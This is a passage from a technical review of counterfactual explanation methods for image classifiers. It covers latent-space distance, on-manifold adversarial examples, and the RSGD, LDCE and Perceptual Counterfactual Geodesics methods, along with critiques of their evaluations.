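This and the scene wheels suggest that latent distance usually orders images along a smooth path in a GAN, but that equal distances may not look like equal changes. In a diffusion model's noise space, even a short path can contain jumps. A counterfactual search that ends just beyond such a jump would give a small latent distance for a large visible change.

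### Images found by optimising against a classifier

There is much less evidence on whether people judge images close in latent space to be similar. Zhao and colleagues' pilot with handwritten digits didn't show whether people's choices followed latent distance from image to image. Mecke and colleagues reported ratings for each pair of faces, but the search that produced their optimised faces started from other faces and wasn't designed to stay close.

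Latent-space distance and perceived similarity also sometimes disagreed when people searched for an image by hand. Li and colleagues asked people to reproduce a target picture by steering StyleGAN2 through one of two interfaces, and measured how far each result was from the target in StyleGAN2's style space, another of its latent spaces. In several cases, the researchers thought the result with the larger distance looked more like the target, and they illustrated this with one example. No classifier was involved.

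Good results for paths and random pairs don't carry over to optimised images, because a nearest-code search selects the code with the new label that has the smallest latent distance from the original. Suppose ten codes with that label produce images that look equally different from the original, but their latent distances range from 8 to 12. The search returns the code at 8, so it favours codes whose latent distance understates the visible change.

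The classifier can also cause the opposite error. Many of the image changes that Buzhinsky and colleagues found to alter the label were hard to see, and for these, latent distance overstates the visible change. The two errors could partly cancel in an average over many images, but the distances for individual images would still be unreliable.

A direct test would be to run a nearest-code search from many original images and ask people to rate how similar each original is to its counterfactual. The test would also need control images at the same latent distances in random directions. Mecke and colleagues already provide such a baseline for StyleGAN2 faces, where 84% of ratings were still "same person" after a random move of 19. If a search against a classifier produced faces at that distance in the same latent space, and a much higher or lower share of ratings were "same person", latent distance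 would not be measuring visible change in the counterfactual images used for the explanation.

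## Label changes without a change in meaning, and the distances proposed instead

A latent search can change a classifier's label without changing what the picture shows. A generator excludes most adversarial speckle, but a classifier can still misclassify images that the generator produces.

### Adversarial examples on the image manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) studied on-manifold adversarial examples, which are changed images that stay on the image manifold. The classifier gives such an image a new label, even though its original class is still the most probable one under the real data.

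The researchers first tested whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. They used pictures of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. A program drew each picture from a few known numbers, so they knew the manifold exactly. They altered pixels until a classifier changed its label, then searched for the closest picture the program could have drawn. This was nearly always the original letter, so almost all of the perturbation pointed away from the manifold. The result supports the idea that searching with a generator excludes speckle.

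But the program could also draw transformed versions of the original letters that fooled the classifier. Because the search didn't change which letter was drawn, the new label was certainly wrong.

No such program exists for handwritten characters, clothing or portraits, so Stutz and his co-authors trained a separate generator for each class. Starting from the code z₀ of a test image, they solved

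max over ζ:  ℓ(f(g(z₀ + ζ)), y)  subject to  ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

Here ζ is the change in the code and y is the original label, so a higher loss means the classifier is more wrong. Under the L∞ limit, each of the code's 10 entries can change by at most 0.3, so the L2 length of ζ is at most 0.95, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two random codes.

A generator trained only on eights should draw only eights, so a classifier that gives one of its images any other label should be wrong. The search removed the tail of an 8 in one example and the collar of a pullover in another. Such images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. But a generator trained on eights can sometimes draw something that isn't an 8, and most of the altered portraits were not very realistic. The letters are therefore the cleanest evidence that on-manifold adversarial examples exist.

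Stutz and colleagues also trained classifiers on sets of 250 to 40,000 images. The classifiers that made fewer errors on test images were harder to fool on the manifold, but ordinary pixel attacks succeeded about as often whatever the test error. The researchers conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially the ability to classify new images correctly. This probably explains why latent distance tracked accuracy rather than pixel robustness in the experiments of Zhao, Buzhinsky and their colleagues.

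An on-manifold adversarial example can still be informative. A missing tail, for instance, is easy to see and shows that the classifier relied on the tail to recognise an 8. Such an example fails as an explanation when the change is hard to see or interpret, as with many of the label changes that Buzhinsky and colleagues found.

### Whether a distance can tell explanations from adversarial examples

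Wachter and colleagues hoped to separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by requiring the changed input to be possible and by using a distance that, unlike those in the standard attacks, favours changes to few variables. They thought counterfactuals could not reliably explain image classifiers until researchers had a better description of the space of natural images.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both suggestions. Against the first, they cite an attack by Su, Vargas and Sakurai that changes a single pixel. The change is as sparse as possible and visible to a person, but it explains nothing. Against the second, they point out that adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed. An attacker can physically make such an image, so it is hard to call it impossible.

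In their view, the same computation yields an explanation for a loan decision but an adversarial example for a photograph because the inputs differ in what they mean to people. "If your income had been £45,000" is an explanation because income means something to the applicant. The redness of one pixel has no such meaning by itself, and the features a person would mention are spread over many pixels. Neither a sparse nor a dense change to the pixels will isolate those features.

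Browne and Swift suggest looking for meaning inside the network. If a hidden unit reliably responded to hubcaps, one could report that a picture labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if that unit had been more active. But many units have no clear meaning, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

The single-pixel attack shows only that sparsity isn't enough, so some other distance might still work. The argument about meaning also applies to single entries of a latent code. But a direction such as "older face" does mean something, so a latent space can contain meaningful changes even if its L2 distance doesn't distinguish them from other changes.

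Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, draws a different distinction between the two. He defines a counterfactual as the closest input with a different label, whether or not that label is correct. An adversarial example must have a wrong label and be close to the original, but it needn't be the closest such input. To show that the two concepts differ, he imagines a classifier that is never wrong. It has no adversarial examples, but the nearest 9 to a given 3 is still a counterfactual.

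He insists on the closest input because a more distant one may contain needless changes. Suppose a bank's program would grant an applicant a loan if their salary were higher, whatever their gender. An explanation that changed both salary and gender would wrongly suggest that gender mattered.

Freiesleben also explains why searches on images so often return misclassified images. Training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those of different classes lie far apart. The closest input with another label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and classifiers are unreliable on such inputs. He calls it an open empirical question whether a better distance would produce fewer adversarial examples.

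His definitions allow an image to be both a counterfactual and an adversarial example, and for some classifiers it must be both. Suppose that in every direction a classifier changes its label after the image has changed by 1, but the true class changes only after the image has changed by 2. The closest image with a new label is then mislabeled under any distance that grows steadily in each direction, because the fault is in the classifier and not in the distance.

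Zaher and colleagues agree with Browne and Swift that requiring realistic images isn't enough, citing on-manifold adversarial examples. But they argue that a distance can distinguish meaningful changes from adversarial ones if it measures changes in the right features. Others had already tried to correct latent search by changing the gradient step or the generator.

### Correcting each gradient step

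*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* replaces the ordinary latent gradient step with

z ← z − η r / ‖r‖,  where  r = M(z)⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the code, η is the step size, and M(z) is the pullback metric, which measures a small latent step by the change it causes in the image. Multiplying by the inverse of M shortens the step in directions where the generator's output changes quickly and lengthens it where the output changes slowly. The method is called Riemannian stochastic gradient descent (RSGD).

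For the two-pixel generator g(z₁, z₂) = (10z₁, 0.1z₂) and a classifier that adds the two pixel values, the correction changes the search direction from (10, 0.1) to (0.1, 10). Moving in the new direction changes both pixels by the same amount, which matches the classifier's equal sensitivity to both.

RSGD also removes the problem of two generators that produce the same images from rearranged codes, because with small enough steps it gives the same sequence of images for both. But RSGD has no term for the distance from the original. It changes the route of the search but doesn't guarantee that the search ends at the nearest label change.

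For a VAE, whose decoder gives each output value a mean and a spread, M has a second part that depends on the spread. The spread grows for codes unlike those of the training data. A step that increases it counts as long, so the search tends to avoid such codes. In a test on an artificial surface, RSGD went around a hole in the data that ordinary gradient steps crossed.

A variant called RSGD-C measures change in the features of the classifier's last hidden layer instead of in the raw output. According to the paper, this metric should be larger near the decision boundary, where those features should change quickly.

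The experiments used tables of personal records, not images. On census data, where the classifier predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, 50 ordinary steps changed the label for 99% of people, and 50 RSGD steps did so for 70%. RSGD stayed much closer to the original record, with a total absolute change of 1.00 against 2.97, but it had also made less progress. A fairer comparison is between 100 RSGD steps and 50 ordinary steps with a penalty on distance from the original record. RSGD then changed the label for 96% of people with a total change of 1.44, against 99% and 1.60 for the penalized steps. Its records were also closer to the nearest training record (0.06 against 0.12), although the classifier was slightly less confident in their new label.

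For images, the pixel-based correction has a drawback that these tables could hardly reveal. If M is JᵀJ, the corrected step changes the image by

J (JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ ∇ₓℓ

where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. This is the part of the pixel gradient that the generator can produce. An adversarial attack follows the same pixel gradient, so RSGD moves as nearly like a pixel attack as the image manifold allows. It undoes the generator's distortion but gives up some of the protection that came from the generator's reluctance to make certain changes.

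### Guiding a diffusion model

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, found that gradient descent directly in the large latent space of a modern autoencoder produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes. The autoencoder alone does not keep the images meaningful in such a search, so they added a diffusion model trained on the same kind of latent code.

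Their method, LDCE, works as follows:

1. Encode the original image and add noise to its code.
2. Estimate the clean code from the noisy one and decode it into an image.
3. Compute the gradient that would make the classifier more confident in the new label, and the gradient that would bring the image closer to the original.
4. Discard the parts of the classifier's gradient that disagree with the diffusion model.
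5. Use the remaining gradients to guide one denoising step, and repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

The distance in step 3 is L1 between images, so LDCE searches with latent codes but doesn't penalise latent distance.

Step 4 uses the diffusion model to find a direction towards the new class. The model can denoise an image with or without a description of what it should show, and the difference between the two results gives this direction. LDCE compares this direction with the classifier's gradient at each position in the code. If the angle between them exceeds a threshold, it sets the classifier's gradient there to zero.

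In a later version of *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (LDCE), Schrodi, Farid and colleagues tested the filter on a ResNet-50 classifier of ImageNet photographs. One variant of LDCE used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet classes, and the other used Stable Diffusion with text prompts.

| Diffusion model | Filter | FID | Pixel L2 | L2 between autoencoder codes | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
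| ImageNet classes | No | 21.70 | 41 | 36 | 98.4% |
| ImageNet classes | Yes | 14.03 | 42 | 36 | 83.1% |
| Text prompts | No | 38.0 | 31 | 42 | 98.5% |
| Text prompts | Yes | 21.0 | 41 | 31 | 84.4% |

The filter made the images much more realistic, but about one search in six then failed to change the label. With text prompts, the filter also moved images farther from the originals in pixel distance but closer in the distance between autoencoder codes. Schrodi and colleagues prefer the autoencoder distance because fine detail affects it less. But a search in such a space can change the label without visibly changing the image, so a small distance doesn't show that the change was meaningful.

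"Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations" (LDCE) also treats lower values of the similarity score S³ as better, whereas most researchers prefer higher ones, because a low value means that something recognisable has changed. For turning zebras into sorrel horses, LDCE with the ImageNet model scored 0.78 and changed the label in 88% of cases. One version of ACE, an earlier diffusion method, scored 0.92 and changed the label in 47%. Staying close to the original image and visibly changing its meaning are competing aims, and neither a high nor a low S³ captures both.

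The most convincing evidence for LDCE doesn't depend on any distance. The classifier had labelled a young bald eagle "kite", and the counterfactual for "bald eagle" had a white head, which young birds lack. Schrodi and colleagues collected 50 more photographs of bald eagles without white heads, and the classifier got 88% of them wrong. The counterfactuals had also suggested that it would struggle with painted wooden spoons and closed-toe sandals, and it misclassified 74% and 48% of these. After they retrained the classifier's last layer on half of the new photographs, the error rates on the other half fell by 40, 32 and 16 percentage points respectively.

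In a similar check on portraits, LDCE tended to add glasses when it altered a face so that the classifier would rate it as older. An image editor then added glasses to 50 young faces and removed them from 50 old ones. The classifier's output moved by 7.6% towards "old" when glasses were added and by 8.7% towards "young" when they were removed. Checks like these test whether an explanation shows what the classifier relies on.

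The filter can also hide what the classifier relies on. If a label depends on a texture that the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class, the filter removes that part of the gradient. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal, but say it never adds features of its own. They suggest generating several counterfactuals with different noise. Their method also sometimes distorts secondary objects, and it may work poorly on specialised images such as medical scans.

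They found a more serious version of this problem in DVCE, an earlier diffusion method that relies on a second, adversarially trained classifier to keep changes meaningful. When they removed the classifier DVCE was supposed to explain and kept only the second one, the images looked very similar, which means that much of the explanation had described the second classifier.

### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

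Zaher and colleagues presented their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The method also relies on an adversarially trained network, one trained on adversarial examples so that it classifies them correctly. Such a network must be insensitive to small pixel patterns that would change an ordinary network's output, and earlier studies found that its features match human judgments of similarity more closely.

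PCG measures a small change in an image x with the metric

G(x) = Σₖ (1/Nₖ) JₖᵀJₖ

The sum runs over several layers of the network. Jₖ contains the derivatives of layer k's outputs with respect to the pixels, and Nₖ, the number of those outputs, keeps large layers from dominating the sum. The main experiments used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to withstand L2 perturbations of up to 3, with the sum taken over five stages from the first layer to the last block. Combining G with the generator's Jacobian gives a pullback metric on the latent space. The classifier being explained is a different network and isn't used to compute the metric.

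The method then searches for a whole path of codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T from the original image to the counterfactual. It measures the path by its energy:

E = (T/2) Σᵢ Σₖ (1/Nₖ) ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²

where hₖ is the output of layer k. Low energy means a short path with even steps. Take a path of length 6 in two steps. If both steps have length 3, the energy is 3² + 3² = 18, and if they have lengths 1 and 5, it is 1² + 5² = 26. For evenly spaced steps the energy is always half the squared length of the path. Adding a classification loss therefore gives Wachter's formula again, with squared path length in place of squared L2 distance.

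The search has two phases.

**Phase 1** starts with a real image of the target class, such as a photograph of a dog if the original shows a cat. PCG encodes both images and draws a straight line between their codes. It then keeps the two ends fixed and adjusts the points between them for 200 steps to reduce the path's energy. The result approximates a geodesic from the cat to the dog.

**Phase 2** releases the dog's end of the path and minimises

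E + λ ℓ(f(g(z_T)), y′)

for 300 steps. The energy pulls the end towards the cat, while the classification loss keeps its label "dog". The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps, reaching about 0.3.

Every 50 steps, PCG also re-anchors the path by taking the point closest to the original that the classifier already labels "dog" and making it the new end. It then inserts midpoints between neighbouring codes to restore the number of points and continues. This resembles moving back along a straight line from a counterfactual to find the nearest point with the new label, except that PCG moves along a path it has already adjusted to the metric.

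### Results on animal faces

Zaher and colleagues tested PCG with StyleGAN2 on AFHQ, a collection of photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. They compared it with REVISE, RSGD, RSGD-C and plain gradient descent on the classification loss, which they call VSGD.

| Method | Pixel L2 | Robust-feature distance | LPIPS | FID | Semantic margin | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 2.70 | 0.85 | 18.5 | −0.48 | 98% |
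| VSGD | 1.49 | 2.90 | 0.93 | 23.5 | −0.14 | 92% |
| RSGD | 1.32 | 1.85 | 0.61 | 12.9 | 0.03 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 | 1.75 | 0.59 | 12.7 | 0.05 | 94% |
| PCG | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 8.3 | 0.74 | 95% |

REVISE was closest to the originals in pixel L2, which is unsurprising because it penalises pixel distance. PCG was much closer by the other two distances. The pattern was the same for portraits (robust-feature distances of 0.22 against 2.78) and plant leaves (0.20 against 2.87). Changing the generator to StyleGAN3 made little difference.

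The semantic margin is the most direct test of whether an image's meaning has changed along with its label. It uses the features of an adversarially trained network to compare a counterfactual with the 16 most similar training images from the target class and the 16 most similar from other classes. A positive value means that the counterfactual is closer to the target class. The classifier gave REVISE's images the new label in 98% of cases, but their average margin was clearly negative, meaning that they still resembled other classes more.

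Zaher and colleagues judge every REVISE image they show to be an adversarial example, along with many of the RSGD and RSGD-C images. The RSGD results fit the argument that a pixel-based correction brings the search closer to a pixel attack.

However, REVISE's images have an average LPIPS distance of 0.85, which is larger than the 0.67 that Mecke and colleagues measured between unrelated faces. The comparison is rough, since the pictures differ and the version of LPIPS may too, but it suggests that REVISE produced distorted pictures rather than imperceptibly changed copies of the originals.

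### How much of the improvement comes from the distance

The robust-feature distance resembles what PCG minimises, so it may favour PCG. To reduce this bias, Zaher and colleagues computed the distance with an Inception-V3 network instead of the ResNet-50 that defines PCG's metric. But adversarial training probably makes both networks insensitive to similar patterns, so the change only partly addresses the problem. LPIPS and L1 pixel distance are better evidence because neither uses an adversarially trained network. PCG did better on both, with an L1 distance of 0.79 against 1.20 for REVISE.

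The robust-feature distance also exaggerates the gap between PCG and REVISE. It doesn't compare the features of the two images directly but extrapolates from the network's slopes at the original image, and this extrapolation is accurate only for small changes. A version of LPIPS with a robust network compares the features directly, and it gave 0.17 for PCG and 0.67 for REVISE, a ratio of about four instead of nine.

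No human raters judged the images. The claim that the metric follows human perception relies on earlier work on adversarially trained networks, which are robust only near the kind of image they were trained on. A metric based on an ImageNet network may therefore match human perception reasonably well for cats and dogs but poorly for X-rays. A small study with human raters could have tested whether PCG's images look closer to the originals than the others do.

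A larger problem is that the metric alone doesn't discourage adversarial examples. Suppose an adversarially trained network responds to the length of a snout but not to speckle, while the classifier responds to both. If distance counts only changes in the adversarially trained network's features, adding speckle moves the image almost no distance. The nearest image with the new label is then the original plus speckle, if the generator can produce it. Zaher and colleagues state that their metric assigns large distances to changes that adversarial training suppresses, but their formula implies the opposite, because it measures the length of a step by how much the adversarially trained network's features change.

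One of their experiments supports this. When they kept λ at 0.0001 instead of raising it, only 37% of the searches kept the target label. On images for which every setting kept it, the average LPIPS distance was 0.05 with the fixed λ and 0.21 with the usual schedule. Images with the new label therefore existed at about a quarter of the distance that PCG normally returns. A distance of 0.05 is hardly enough to turn a cat into a dog, so these closer images may well be adversarial. Either way, PCG's usual result isn't the nearest label change under its own metric.

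PCG probably avoids adversarial images because of its starting point. It begins with a real image of a dog and works backwards towards the cat, so it can stop at a picture that still looks like a dog before it reaches any adversarial image near the cat. Zaher and colleagues call this initialisation critical. The other methods all started from the original image, so the comparison tests the starting point as well as the metric. Running REVISE backwards from the same dog image, or shortening a straight latent path in the same way, would help to separate the two effects.

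Using only the early and middle layers of the ResNet-50, which mostly respond to simpler patterns, PCG still scored 12.2 on a version of FID that uses a robust network, where lower is better. The best of the other methods scored 28.3. Adding high-level features improved PCG further, but it kept much of its advantage without them.

When a method uses a target-class example, the result also depends on which example is chosen. Zaher and colleagues ran PCG 15 times on each image with different examples. For cats turned into dogs, the results varied only about a fifth as much as random dogs do. But the two least similar results for an image were on average 0.17 apart on LPIPS, which isn't much less than the 0.24 between an original and its counterfactual. Someone who sees only one result may attribute to the classifier a detail that came from the example.

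The experiments also don't include a method that minimises squared latent distance, ‖z − z₀‖², so they don't show how such a search would have performed. REVISE penalises the distance between images, while VSGD, RSGD and RSGD-C have no distance term. The version of RSGD tested also lacks the part of the metric that steers the search away from unfamiliar codes in a VAE, because StyleGAN doesn't estimate its own uncertainty.

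Zaher and colleagues provide indirect evidence against straight-line latent distance. They compared paths between an original image and its PCG counterfactual. Along a straight line between the two codes, neighbouring images differed by an average of 0.51 on LPIPS, more than twice the usual distance between the original and the counterfactual. Along the PCG path, they differed by 0.07. The straight line between the codes of two similar images can therefore pass through very different images. The comparison does not include the L2 distance between the codes.

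Changing the classifier also helped. When Zaher and colleagues used plain gradient descent with no distance term, the average LPIPS distance was 0.89 for an ordinary classifier and 0.41 for an adversarially trained one. PCG did better still, at 0.23 on an ordinary classifier. The improvement from adversarial training supports the view that many adversarial counterfactuals come from the classifier's own errors rather than from the choice of distance. But it doesn't solve the original problem, because the robust classifier is a different network from the one someone wanted to explain.

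A method that avoids those errors may therefore leave out something true about the classifier. If a faint smudge turns "cat" into "dog", a counterfactual with a longer snout shows one way to change the label but does not show an easier one. The test that revealed the problem with DVCE could also show how much PCG's images depend on the classifier. PCG produced similar changes for two classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, mainly in the ears, muzzle and fur. This may mean that the classifiers rely on the same features, or that the path and the metric determine most of the result.

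PCG is better evidence that a search can produce meaningful changes than that a distance can guarantee them. It also partly supports Browne and Swift. The metric uses features from a second network, which learned to recognise 1,000 kinds of object from human labels, and that training supplies the meaning they found missing from pixels.

PCG took 3.4 minutes per image on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, with images 512 pixels square and 10 steps in the path (T = 10). VSGD took 1.6 minutes. RSGD took 5.7 because it solves a system of equations at every step. PCG took 7.8 minutes with 1,024-pixel images, and 10.9 minutes with 512-pixel images and 25 steps in the path. At the first settings, using PCG to score a classifier on 10,000 images would take about 24 days on one H100. Training a new StyleGAN2 took about 140 hours more, so the method is more practical for explaining a few decisions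 than for comparing many classifiers.
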